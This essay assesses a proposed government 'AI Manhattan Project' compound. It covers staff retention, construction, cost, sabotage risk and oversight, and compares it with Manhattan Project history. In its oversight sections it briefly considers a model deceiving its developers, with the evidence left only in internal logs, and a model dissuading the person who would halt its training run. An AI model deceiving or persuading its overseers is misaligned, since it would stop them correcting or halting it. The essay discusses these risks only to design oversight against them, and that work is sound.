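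China paid well to get such people. Reuters found government documents from a recruitment drive that offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. Inside the laboratory, about 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble machine parts from ASML and other makers while a camera films each desk. They earn a bonus when they succeed.

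The strictest living conditions Reuters describes are at Huawei, which coordinates much of the wider effort. Staff on its chip teams often sleep at work and are not allowed to go home during the week. Teams with more sensitive tasks have limited access to their phones, and managers keep the teams apart so none knows what the others are doing.

Reuters relied on a few anonymous sources for most of this, though two people separately confirmed the false identities. Huawei and the Chinese government did not respond to its questions. In 2026 Reuters repeated that the prototype exists and is years from production, but it was citing its own earlier story, so the laboratory still lacks independent confirmation.

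If the account is accurate, China can staff a guarded site today with money, patriotism and pressure. But these engineers have to be on site because the machine is there, and few other employers want retired ASML specialists. AI researchers, by contrast, can work from anywhere with a fast connection and have many employers to choose from.

The restrictions could also drive away some of the people China wants to keep. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Bloomberg concluded that ambitious specialists may have to decide early in their careers whether to stay in China. Young researchers who expect to lose their passports after a promotion have a reason to leave before they are promoted.

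### What American researchers could do instead

A frontier researcher in San Francisco has more choices than anyone at Los Alamos had. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth more than $100 million. Several people left its new superintelligence team within weeks of joining, including two who returned to OpenAI, and they could change employers without moving house.

Money alone may not keep people in a compound, but the government would have to come close to matching what they earn now. An ordinary federal employee can't earn a salary much above $200,000 a year. Groves avoided a similar problem by working through universities and companies. The Manhattan District thought some scientists were asking for too much, but paid them because the project needed them. University scientists probably got the largest raises, to make up for the academic freedom, lecture fees and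 prestige they had lost. Groves and the under secretary of war had to approve salaries above $9,000 a year.

The government could use contractors again, but it would also have to account for company shares, which make up much of a researcher's pay. Shares usually vest over several years, so a researcher who quits early loses the unvested ones. If Anthropic moved its own staff into a compound, those shares would give them a reason to stay. If the government hired them directly, it would have to compensate them for the shares they gave up. Researchers who have already sold shares are harder to keep. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion worth, and many of them no longer need a salary.

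Nobody seems to have published a survey asking frontier researchers whether they would move to a guarded site. The nearest evidence concerns military projects that did not require anyone to live at one. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, under which the company helped the Pentagon analyze drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract expire. But in 2020 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed American AI professionals and found that most felt positive or neutral about working on projects funded by the Defense Department. They were more willing to do humanitarian work than battlefield work.

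Employers now retain these researchers fairly well. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that about 80 percent of Anthropic's employees stayed at least two years, compared with 67 percent at OpenAI. If a compound retained its first 300 researchers at similar rates, between 60 and 100 would leave within two years. If it did only as well as Oak Ridge's operators, about 170 would leave in the first year. Each would leave knowing algorithmic secrets, so ordinary turnover would release more knowledge than a spy might steal.

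American law gives the government few ways to prevent this. Courts don't order people to keep working for an employer. Secrecy agreements can forbid a former employee to reveal classified information, but it is hard to prove that someone has used a remembered method at a new job. The State Department can revoke a passport on national security grounds, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 1981, but a general travel ban on researchers who have done nothing wrong would almost certainly be challenged in court.

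Moving the researchers out of California might make it easier to limit where they worked next, because many other states enforce reasonable agreements not to join a competitor and California does not. But since 2024 California has also claimed the right to ignore such agreements signed elsewhere, so a researcher who moved back to San Francisco might not be bound. A simpler method is to pay departing researchers to wait until some of what they know is out of date. Google DeepMind has reportedly kept some departing staff in Britain on its payroll for up to a year while they were barred from joining a rival.

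Researchers would have the strongest reason to stay if nobody outside the compound were doing the same work. The Harrises assume something like this when they write about being left behind, and Aschenbrenner's proposed merger of the leading developers would come close to making it true within the United States. Without a merger, a researcher who disliked the compound could do similar work for a competitor in San Francisco.

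Even after a merger, researchers could still work for foreign employers. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, Mistral is in Paris, and China has several strong developers. The number of AI specialists moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, according to Stanford University figures cited by The Next Web. A foreign researcher who might have come to San Francisco for a few years could easily decide against a guarded site in the desert.

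## Could a compound be built in time, paid for and defended?

Los Alamos opened less than four months after the Army asked for the land. An AI compound with a large data center would take years to build, and each gigawatt of computers would cost about as much as the whole Manhattan Project. Rival governments could also watch the construction from space, which nobody could do in 1943.

### From seized land to first operation

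In a memo of November 25, 1942, the Army declared a "military necessity" for about 54,000 acres at Los Alamos and gave the purpose as a "demolition range". All but 8,900 acres were already public land, according to *Los Alamos: Beginning of an Era*. The Atomic Heritage Foundation recounts that the boys' school there got its notice on December 7 and its students hurried to finish their school year by February. The school left 54 buildings, half of them living quarters, so the scientists who arrived in March had buildings from the start.

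The production sites took longer because the Army had to build reactors and factories of a kind no one had built before. General Groves approved the purchase of the Oak Ridge land on September 19, 1942 (Voices of the Manhattan Project, *Oak Ridge, TN*). The experimental reactor there started on November 4, 1943 and was making plutonium by the end of the month (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*).

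| Site | Start | First operation | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos laboratory | Army memo, November 1942 | First recruits, March 1943 | Under 4 months |
| Oak Ridge experimental reactor | Land approved, September 1942 | November 1943 | 13 to 14 months |
| First Hanford reactor | Land approved, February 1943 | September 1944 | Almost 20 months |
| Large US data centers today | Construction begins | One gigawatt of power | 12 to 43 months |

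The last row leaves out the time it takes to find land and get permits. The table also makes Los Alamos look faster than it was, because the lab needed another 28 months to test a bomb.

The wartime project moved fast partly because Groves built before he knew what would work. DuPont had been building at Hanford for months when the Oak Ridge reactor first ran. An AI project could take the same risk by starting construction before settling the security design, but it might then have to tear out walls.

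### The evictions

Farmers around Hanford got eviction notices on March 6, 1943, and most had 30 days to leave. The Army let some people near the edge of the site stay until after the harvest because the country needed food. *Displacement at Hanford* (Schroeder 2024) puts the number displaced at about 2,000, while the National Park Service's *About Hanford* puts it at about 1,500. Prisoners picked the fruit the farmers left behind, and workers dug up the cemetery at White Bluffs and reburied the dead in another town.

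Many of the farmers sued over the price the government had paid them, and courts often doubled it. The Wanapum, who had lived in the valley for thousands of years, got permission to fish near White Bluffs in 1943 and lost it two years later.

The version of the official history on Atomic Archive mentions only "relatively few families" on marginal farmland at Oak Ridge. The Y-12 National Security Complex's *Before Y-12* gives a figure of some 3,000 people on about 1,000 farms. At Los Alamos the Army took 36 homesteads. The government later acknowledged that it had paid Hispanic homesteaders less than others and that they had no lawyers, according to the National Park Service's *Hispanic Homesteaders and the Los Alamos National Laboratory*.

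Getting land wouldn't be the slow part of building a compound today, just as it wasn't during World War II. The government already owns suitable land, so it probably wouldn't need to evict anyone. The four sites it has offered to data center developers include Oak Ridge. If officials did want private land, they could still take it quickly, although a 1970 law normally gives residents 90 days' notice and help with moving.

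### Construction and power today

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt at 1 to 3.6 years. The fastest case is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Elon Musk's xAI planned to bring to that size in 12 months. A gigawatt is a little more than San Diego uses on average.

Getting power to a data center usually takes longer than constructing the building. The shell goes up in 18 to 24 months in most US markets, but the average wait for power is four years, according to the trade journalist Lori Lovely (2026) in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* The country has enough electricity overall. In *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Epoch AI expects US AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and 30 gigawatts is about 5 percent of average US generation. The delay comes from connecting so much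 demand at one point on the grid. At least three of the seven sites in OpenAI's Stargate project will burn natural gas on site to avoid the wait for a grid connection, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*.

Energy specialists told Harris and Harris in 2025 that a gas plant of several hundred megawatts took five to seven years to build, and that the government could cut this to just over two by removing permitting and supply bottlenecks. Manufacturers had already sold out of gas turbines.

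In December 2024, Energy Department staff told the Harrises that nobody could assemble more than one gigawatt of power in one place within a couple of years. That was slightly too pessimistic. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that a data center Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 1.037 gigawatts for its computers by November 2026. The Harrises thought three to five gigawatts were possible if the government exempted a site from regulations. The largest site on Epoch's list of plans, a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin, will have only about 2.26 gigawatts in 2028, but no site has had the exemptions the Harrises wanted, so their estimate remains untested.

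### New buildings or old ones?

The Harrises knew of several teams studying whether an existing data center could be refitted to Security Level 5 (SL5), which sounds faster than building a new one. The teams' preliminary answer was no. To keep spies from picking up signals, builders have to leave space between the servers and both the inner and outer walls, which changes the size and shape of the building. The Harrises don't name the teams or publish their work, so the answer may be too pessimistic, but it fits the SL5 draft standard's early focus on buildings.

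The Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank, advised the White House to create "Special Compute Zones", where companies could quickly build clusters of at least five gigawatts. Some would go on federal land or at retired coal plants, which already have high-capacity power lines. The government would speed up permits and financing, and in return companies would have to accept strict security. The institute also proposed building a smaller, highly secure pilot data center first, so that builders could learn from it.

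The Harrises would start even smaller, with a single AI chip or a group of eight. Experts would attack it, and engineers would fix the weaknesses the experts found before anyone built at scale. That seems wise, but it adds time at the start of the schedule.

If Congress approved a compound in January 2027, design and permits took six months, and construction took two years, the data center would open in mid-2029. An average wait for grid power would delay the opening to 2031. Aschenbrenner expected researchers to move by 2028 at the latest. They could meet that date if the government refitted an office building and connected it to the companies' existing data centers, but the model weights would remain in buildings that a foreign state could probably break into.

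### What it would cost

The Manhattan Project had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war, or roughly $40 billion in today's prices. The adjusted figure understates the burden, because the economy was much smaller then. Berg and Ho (2025) calculate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that the project took 0.4 percent of national output in its peak year, a share equal to about $122 billion in 2025. The Apollo program peaked at 0.8 percent, or $244 billion.

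Private companies have already passed both. In the first quarter of 2026, investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking came to 1.4 percent of US output, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That pace amounts to more than $400 billion a year. *US Data Center Construction Drops for First Time Since 2020*, a blog post by Introl, which sells data center services, puts the largest cloud companies' total capital spending at nearly $700 billion, including sites abroad and computers for other work. In June, Epoch expected that by the third quarter five of these companies would be spending more on construction and equipment than their businesses brought in, and would need to borrow or draw on savings.

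A data center with a gigawatt of server power costs about $44 billion, by Epoch AI's estimate, including $30 billion for computers and networking. A compound with only the researchers and the computers for their experiments might need 100 megawatts, which would cost $4.4 billion. Nobody seems to have published a price for an SL5 version, but if security tripled the cost of everything except computers and networking, the compound would cost $7.2 billion, which Congress could pay without much strain. A five-gigawatt site would cost $360 billion on the same assumptions.

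### Who would pay

Harris and Harris had the larger kind of project in mind, and they doubted that the government could fund it all. They expected the biggest cloud companies to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal budget that Congress sets annually. They thought a national project would cost significantly more than $300 billion a year, including security and oversight.

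Congress might approve such a sum after a frightening demonstration of what AI could do, but the Harrises warn that by then it would probably be too late to build a secure site. Money can arrive within weeks of a shock, but electrical transformers and shielded buildings take longer. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's forecast, in which a shock pushes Washington into action.

The Harrises would therefore keep private investors and let them earn returns from some of the project's output. If the project developed a model that could clearly be sold securely, the profits would go to the companies' original investors. The government could also give investors tax breaks. Taxpayers would pay directly for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, which investors have little reason to fund. The Harrises want Congress to provide this money without an expiry date, so that a budget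 dispute couldn't halt the work.

This plan would spare the Treasury most of the cost, but someone inside the project would have to decide whether each model was safe to sell while investors waited for the answer. If officials kept the best models secret for years, the returns might be too small to attract the next $100 billion. The Manhattan Project did not have this conflict because DuPont built Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar.

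### Epoch AI's estimate of a national project

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 the largest training run a national project could carry out by the end of 2027. They measured its size in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and assumed that the government would bring private AI computers under one project.

They started with three years of spending at Apollo's peak share, 80 percent of it on hardware. A dollar then bought enough hardware for 22 billion operations a second, and they expected that figure to rise by 30 percent a year. They assumed a run of 100 days with the chips working at 40 percent of capacity, and doubled the result because newer chips can do lower-precision arithmetic twice as fast. This gave 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. A second method, based on Nvidia's sales, gave 3 × 10²⁹. They settled on 2 × 10²⁹, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4 and two years ahead of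 the trend.

Companies have since reached that level of spending without a national project. The government could still combine their computers, which remain divided among competitors. Berg and Ho thought this would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year.

A run at one site looks unachievable by their date. It would need 7.4 gigawatts, about three times what the Wisconsin campus will use in 2028. Berg and Ho suggested enlarging the Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has since pulled out of an expansion there. They also suggested requisitioning electricity from nearby plants under the Defense Production Act. The act no longer allows that, so a president would have to rely on putting government orders first, much as the Manhattan Project did with its AAA priority rating.

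The fastest way to build a national project is to spread the training run over several existing sites. The project would then depend on long fiber-optic links, which the Harrises consider too easy to attack.

### Local opposition

On November 3, 2026, US voters opposed data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, by CNBC's count. Lordstown, Ohio, which has a Stargate site, had already banned future data centers, and people in Michigan were fighting another data center, according to Epoch AI. The farmers at Hanford had no vote and learned of the plan after a court had approved it.

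Local bans generally don't bind the federal government on its own land. But a compound would still need power lines, gas pipelines and water, some of which would cross land where neighbors can object or sue. The Harrises want Congress to limit how long lawsuits can delay such projects and the president to exempt them from environmental review. A White House official who had written this kind of exemption told the Harrises that such exemptions can be hard to defend in court.

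Former counterintelligence and special operations staff also told the Harrises that Chinese entities covertly fund environmental groups to delay data centers with lawsuits. Even if some do, the November votes suggest that data centers would face plenty of local opposition anyway. A government that treated its critics as Chinese proxies would probably increase that opposition.

### What a satellite can see

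In 1943 the Army could hide a site's purpose even from people who knew where it was. Schroeder recounts that residents near Hanford guessed the plant would make poison gas or toilet paper. Newspapers kept quiet, and no enemy plane could photograph Washington State.

Today a small research group can find such places remotely. Epoch AI uses satellite images and permits to track 86 data center sites, which have an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. One is a Huawei site at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which Epoch estimates has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

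Epoch AI's staff look for cleared land, then a finished roof, and assume the computers will start about 150 days after that unless cooling or power equipment is missing. They estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment, so the figure could be off by up to a factor of two in either direction. Low-resolution images arrive about every three days. Intelligence agencies have better cameras, and a government site that published no permits would still need cooling.

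A research campus is much easier to hide than a data center. A guarded office of a few hundred people near San Francisco would look like many other companies' offices. A remote desert site would be harder to eavesdrop on, but its new fence and road would attract attention.

But satellites can't show how close the researchers are to superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may judge the balance of power very differently. A closed compound could make this worse. China's analysts would see a huge fenced site but not the results of the work inside, and they might assume the worst.

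### Would a rival attack it?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that a rival would sabotage such a project before it succeeded. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state which built superintelligence would either control it and dominate its rivals or lose control of it and endanger everyone, and that its rivals couldn't accept either outcome.

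They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin by spying, then have insiders or hackers secretly sabotage a training run. If that failed, it might launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. Missiles would be a late resort, which the three think would probably be unnecessary.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes the target as a desert compound, "easily observed by satellite and vulnerable to preemptive attack". It attributes this plan to the congressional commission, which proposed neither a desert site nor a compound. The criticism applies better to the proposals by Aschenbrenner and the Harrises.

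Putting the computers underground wouldn't help much, they argue. Construction could take three to five times as long, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Engineers would struggle to cool the computers or add more later. A rival could also sabotage the site during excavation, or threaten something else that the United States valued.

History gives some reason to doubt that an attack is as likely as they suggest. They mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Neither attack happened, and both countries built their arsenals. Stuxnet did damage Iran's centrifuges, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas bombing a site in Nevada would risk war with a nuclear power. Quiet sabotage is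 much more plausible, since training runs can fail for many ordinary reasons and the victim might never be sure it had been attacked.

Deterrence by sabotage also depends on weak defenses. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that it is stable only while governments can see each other's projects and damage them. They can probably do both while frontier training needs many thousands of chips. Security has to be good enough to stop terrorists but not a foreign state. A compound that reached SL5 would make projects harder to see and damage, which gives a worried rival a reason to strike during the years of construction, before the defenses are ready.

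### The Manhattan trap

Supporters of a race to superintelligence believe that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that these beliefs make racing self-defeating. China can keep up if it can spy on the American project, and if it can't, it may attack because it has no other way to avoid being at America's mercy.

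They see only three reasons China might not try to stop the project. China might not realize what was at stake, but then the United States would have little reason to race. The project might stay secret, which they consider unlikely given the power, equipment and researchers it would need. Or China might expect to win, in which case the race would be so close that neither side could risk slowing down for safety. They add that strict security tends to concentrate the project in one place, so a single strike would do more damage.

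Their alternative is an agreement not to build superintelligence, with ways to check that both sides comply. They model the choice with payoffs for each state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

A state does better by matching its rival, whether the rival holds back or races. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, the average payoff is 10*p* for holding back and 1 + *p* for racing. With these numbers, a state should hold back whenever *p* is more than one in nine.

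The result depends heavily on valuing sole possession at 2. A government that expected to control superintelligence might value it at 12, more than a shared peace, and would then race whatever its rival did. Aschenbrenner seems to think roughly this way. Katzke and Futerman give their own example, in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. A government concerned only with its own survival would build it. An agreement would have to bring the chance of China building one below 10 percent, and China would have to trust American promises too.

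Their conclusion is strongest against a project whose declared aim is to win a race. It applies less to a compound that guards existing work, which might even help an agreement if inspectors could visit. Rendall and colleagues also favor cooperation on safety, and they don't think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, there may still be time for an agreement.

### Walls and offensive operations

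Harris and Harris reply that private companies would provoke the same response. They expect China to wait until an American company is close, then steal the model, wreck the company's data centers and finish the work itself. Several security specialists they spoke to, including former NSA officers, considered this the most likely outcome if nothing changed.

Who owns a site probably matters less than what is inside it. But if the American government ran a public program to reach superintelligence first, China would learn of its intention years before any company had built a superintelligence. Private work is also scattered across many sites. A saboteur who destroyed New Carlisle, the largest, would remove about one gigawatt from a national total in the tens of gigawatts. A five-gigawatt compound would be a much better target.

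The Harrises' visit to a working data center shows how vulnerable such sites are to attack. A former special forces operator thought that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion site, and the site's head of security estimated that repairs would take six months to a year. The Harrises withheld the method of attack, but they say fixing the vulnerability would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Any data center owner could make that fix now, whether or not the government builds a compound.

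Sabotage can also lead to theft. If a saboteur disabled the project's only secure data center, the project's managers would have to stop work or move the weights to a less secure building, where a spy could copy them. So a project in a race must also protect its power and cooling to protect its weights.

This is part of the Harrises' case for disrupting Chinese AI work from the first day. The operators they interviewed told them that nobody knows whether a capability works until they use it against an adversary. Those operators spent their careers running such operations, so their confidence is unsurprising. Their evidence shows that a compound's defenses can fail, but not that sabotaging a Chinese data center would make an American one safer. Such sabotage could easily lead China to retaliate in kind.

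Elsewhere the Harrises suggest a more modest aim of making defenses good enough that an attacker would have to leave evidence, so that the United States could credibly threaten to retaliate. A government could pursue this aim without attacking anyone first.

In the Second World War, the Allies guarded their own nuclear sites and sabotaged Germany's nuclear research. In February 1943, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up equipment at a plant in occupied Norway that supplied German nuclear researchers with heavy water. Germany had already decided against a major effort to build a bomb, so the raid probably didn't delay one. The raid also carried no risk of starting a war, because the Allies and Germany were already at war.

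## Who could see mistakes or abuse inside a closed project?

Aschenbrenner and the Harrises want the state in charge partly because they don't trust company heads with superintelligence. A closed compound would put officials above those company heads, but it would also shut out most of the people who normally notice officials' mistakes.

### Elected government or company chiefs?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares private control of superintelligence to giving Elon Musk final command of the nuclear arsenal. He thinks a chief executive with such a system might be able to overthrow the US government. He also worries that an unvetted employee could misuse the system unnoticed.

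Aschenbrenner argues that the American military could already seize power, and that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have prevented it for hundreds of years. The special arrangements for governing AI companies, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He probably means November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back within five days. He doesn't claim that officials are wiser than executives, and he isn't confident that a government project would handle a crisis well, but he thinks relying on startups would be riskier.

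The institutions whose long record he relies on could find out what the government was doing. A court can rule only on a case that someone brings, and voters can't punish a mistake they never hear about. Nuclear command is also an odd model for shared control, since a president can order a launch alone.

Harris and Harris think the usual checks would fail against superintelligence, whoever owned it. An official appointed for four years could gain more power than any leader in history. Harris and Harris want several leaders to approve any training run that could produce a dangerous model, each representing a different concern: strategy toward rivals, security, or whether people can still control the AI. A full-time technical expert, a kind of ombudsman, would track the risk of losing control and report directly to the project's leadership. Once a model became persuasive enough, nobody would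 be allowed to use it alone.

Specialists in nuclear weapons told the Harrises that some commanders can be authorized to launch in certain circumstances, with extra checks, so that they can respond quickly. An AI project would likewise have to settle in advance which decisions can't wait for someone more senior. But AI operators are harder to restrict than a missile crew, because an AI system will accept almost any instruction they type, while the crew chooses little more than where to aim and whether to fire.

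Requiring several signatures is a safeguard if the signers disagree when they should. In a compound, they would all work for the same project and fear the same rival, and the Harrises accept that security would keep the group small. In 1945, scientists just outside such a group tried to influence it.

### The dissent of 1945

By the spring of 1945 the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago had finished most of its work on the bomb, and some of its scientists began to consider how the government would use it. A committee of seven, led by the physicist James Franck and including Leo Szilard, completed a report on June 11. The committee warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy trust in the United States and start an arms race. It proposed demonstrating the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island.

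Franck took the report to Washington but didn't get to see Secretary of War Henry Stimson. Arthur Compton, who ran the laboratory, left it with one of Stimson's aides. In a covering note, he pointed out that Franck's committee hadn't discussed the deaths a longer war might cause. Compton and three other physicists who advised the government's Interim Committee on atomic policy then considered a demonstration, and replied on June 16 that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The public got a censored version of Franck's report in 1946.

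Szilard tried again in July, petitioning President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Seventy people in Chicago, including Szilard, signed the final version. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer discouraged Edward Teller from circulating the petition.

Szilard's petition had to go through official channels, and so through General Groves, who had once wanted to intern him. Groves held it until August 1, when it reached Stimson's office. Truman was still in Europe and almost certainly didn't see it before the bombing of Hiroshima five days later. When Szilard tried to publish the petition after the war, the Army stopped him, and it stayed classified for more than a decade.

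Compton also had 150 of the Chicago scientists polled that July. Only 15 percent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily. The most popular choice, with 46 percent, was a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Historians still argue about whether that phrase ruled out bombing a city.

Scientists on the Manhattan Project could hold meetings, write reports and collect signatures, and none of them went to prison for it. But they couldn't appeal to Congress or the newspapers without breaking the law, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, could delay their petition until it no longer mattered. Most workers at Oak Ridge couldn't have objected at all, because compartmentalization kept them from knowing they were helping to build a bomb.

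None of this proves that Franck and Szilard were right about Japan. A government can hear a good objection and reject it, but Szilard's probably never reached the president.

### Hanford in 1949 and Mayak in 1957

On the night of December 2, 1949, operators at Hanford deliberately released about 8,000 curies of iodine-131, a radioactive substance that collects in the thyroid gland. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant released fewer than 30. The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb three months before the Hanford release, and the US Air Force wanted to practice finding plutonium plants by their emissions. The operators therefore dissolved reactor fuel that had cooled for only 16 days instead of about three months. The weather changed, and much of the iodine settled over nearby towns and farms.

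The Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and General Electric, which then ran Hanford, all knew about the test. Monitoring staff measured the contamination on local plants. Nobody told the residents, who found out 36 years later, in 1986, when the Energy Department released 19,000 pages of records under pressure from journalists and local activists.

The records also showed that Hanford's routine work had released hundreds of thousands of curies of iodine-131, mostly in its first few years. A later federal study of 3,440 people who had lived in the area as children found no link between their estimated doses and thyroid disease. The researchers had to reconstruct those doses decades later, partly from people's memories of how much milk they drank.

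The Soviet disaster was much larger. On September 29, 1957, a tank of liquid waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in Chelyabinsk-40 after its cooling failed. The explosion released about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Most of it fell near the tank, but about 2 million curies drifted over an area where some 270,000 people lived. Officials moved about 1,000 people out of the nearest villages within ten days and more than 10,000 in all over the next two years, without telling them the real reason. A regional newspaper said the glow in the sky was the northern lights.

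Plant managers, Soviet leaders and the soldiers who cleaned up knew there had been an explosion. By the early 1960s the CIA had reports of it too, and kept them secret. In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, mentioned the disaster in the magazine New Scientist, and the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority dismissed the story as rubbish. The CIA released some of its files the following year, after a freedom of information request. The Soviet government admitted the accident in 1989, 32 years after it happened.

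Secrecy kept many of the people living downwind of Mayak from getting an honest explanation until long after a hostile intelligence agency knew about the site.

Both events date from the early Cold War, when the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both producing weapons material and keeping that production safe. American oversight has improved since then, but outsiders could find failures in an AI compound harder to detect than nuclear accidents, which leave contamination. Soviet ecologists published studies of radioactive lakes and wildlife without stating the cause, and Medvedev and a team at Oak Ridge separately used those papers to confirm that there had been an accident. If a model in a compound tried to deceive its developers, the evidence might exist only in the project's own logs.

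### Seven safety features

The fullest plan for catching such problems comes from Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance but took no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development. She asked how to make a project less dangerous if it did, and proposed seven features:

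1. Reporting rules: technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever they scale up training by a set amount, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities.
2. Pause protocols: any member of the technical staff can halt a training run.
3. A board with binding authority: technical experts can forbid a larger training run or a risky internal use of a model.
4. Audit and risk monitoring: one team checks the safety work, and another estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
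5. A geopolitics division: analysts track rivals' progress and plan for crises.
6. Work on verification: engineers develop ways to check whether countries are obeying a treaty that limits AI.
7. Limits on automated research: the board decides how much authority AI researchers may have and how far they may speed up the work.

Letting employees call a pause should work well in a closed project, because it doesn't depend on anyone outside. Hastings-Woodhouse borrows the idea from Toyota, where any worker on a production line can pull a cord to stop it. One designated person would carry out the halt, and would have no contact with the model so that it couldn't dissuade them. The employee who asked for the halt would have to justify it within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from higher up. A foreign agent could misuse this right to slow the project down, but each false alarm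 would cause little delay. Even a president who wanted to stop a run would have to go through the same person, because an air-gapped data center can't have a remote off switch.

The planned pauses are stricter. They would come before the team starts training a model, after the main phase of training, before the team uses the model internally, and before it gives the model more access. At each pause, the team would have to present a safety case, an argument with evidence that going ahead is safe, and two thirds of the board, or a similar supermajority, would have to agree. Nuclear regulators expect something similar from reactor designers, who must show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years.

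Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for AI much more advanced than today's. She concludes that the project would probably have to pause and should plan for it. Officials who had launched the project to beat China would find a pause very hard to accept. Unlike competing companies, though, a single project could set one threshold for stopping without worrying that a less careful American rival would overtake it.

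### Who would the watchdogs answer to?

Independence matters more for the board. Hastings-Woodhouse wants its experts to have votes, unlike the four physicists in 1945, who could only advise the Interim Committee and were not members. For appointments, she looks to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can come from one party. The Energy Department has to answer that board's recommendations but can reject them, so she would give the AI board stronger powers, closer to those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

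Congress could write those powers into law, but a president might still get around them. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, before his term ended. Members would also be hard to find. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research, because many of the experts at AI companies might already work for the project. Anyone who joined would gain access to secrets they could not discuss in public.

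Auditors would face similar pressure. Federal agencies have inspectors general, who can demand records and take complaints from staff. The Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the public later gets a version without the secret parts. But the secretary of defense can block an investigation on national security grounds, as long as Congress is told. In January 2025, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in one night. Most of these offices also have little expertise in AI. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with the right expertise, like the one Congress created to oversee the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

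The geopolitics division is meant to keep the project from overestimating China's progress, as the Manhattan Project overestimated Germany's. It would be separate from the teams building the AI, who might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. Better intelligence would help only if leaders were willing to act on it. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators in Europe had found that Germany was far from building a bomb, but Groves did not slow the project down.

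The division would also plan for a coup by people inside the project, and Hastings-Woodhouse thinks responding to one might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. But the division couldn't do much about a coup led by the officials it reported to. To stop one, someone outside the project would need the same information as the division and the power to act on it.

Verification is the only part of the project she would put outside the compound, perhaps at Sandia National Laboratories. The verification technology is less sensitive than the AI, so its engineers wouldn't need such strict clearances and could work with other countries. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists tested methods for measuring each other's underground nuclear explosions, although their governments were still rivals. Such work could help a government prove that it had stopped a training run, but it wouldn't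 show whether the project's leaders were abusing a model they already had.

### Whistleblowers with security clearances

A closed project could improve on the companies in one respect, by giving overseers direct access to researchers. Government officials and company researchers have both complained to the Harrises that AI companies use their policy teams to filter what the government hears. The Harrises would have overseers talk to researchers constantly. Researchers would have a duty to report problems, and legal protection if their assessment contradicted their managers'.

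Hastings-Woodhouse proposes adding a formal process for settling disagreements, based on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, would review each complaint. The employee could stay anonymous by having a surrogate present the complaint, and could appeal the decision. But in a team of a few hundred specialists, colleagues could often guess who had complained from the technical details alone.

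For emergencies, she points to CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A similar system might have got Szilard's petition past Groves if someone else had decided what counted as urgent.

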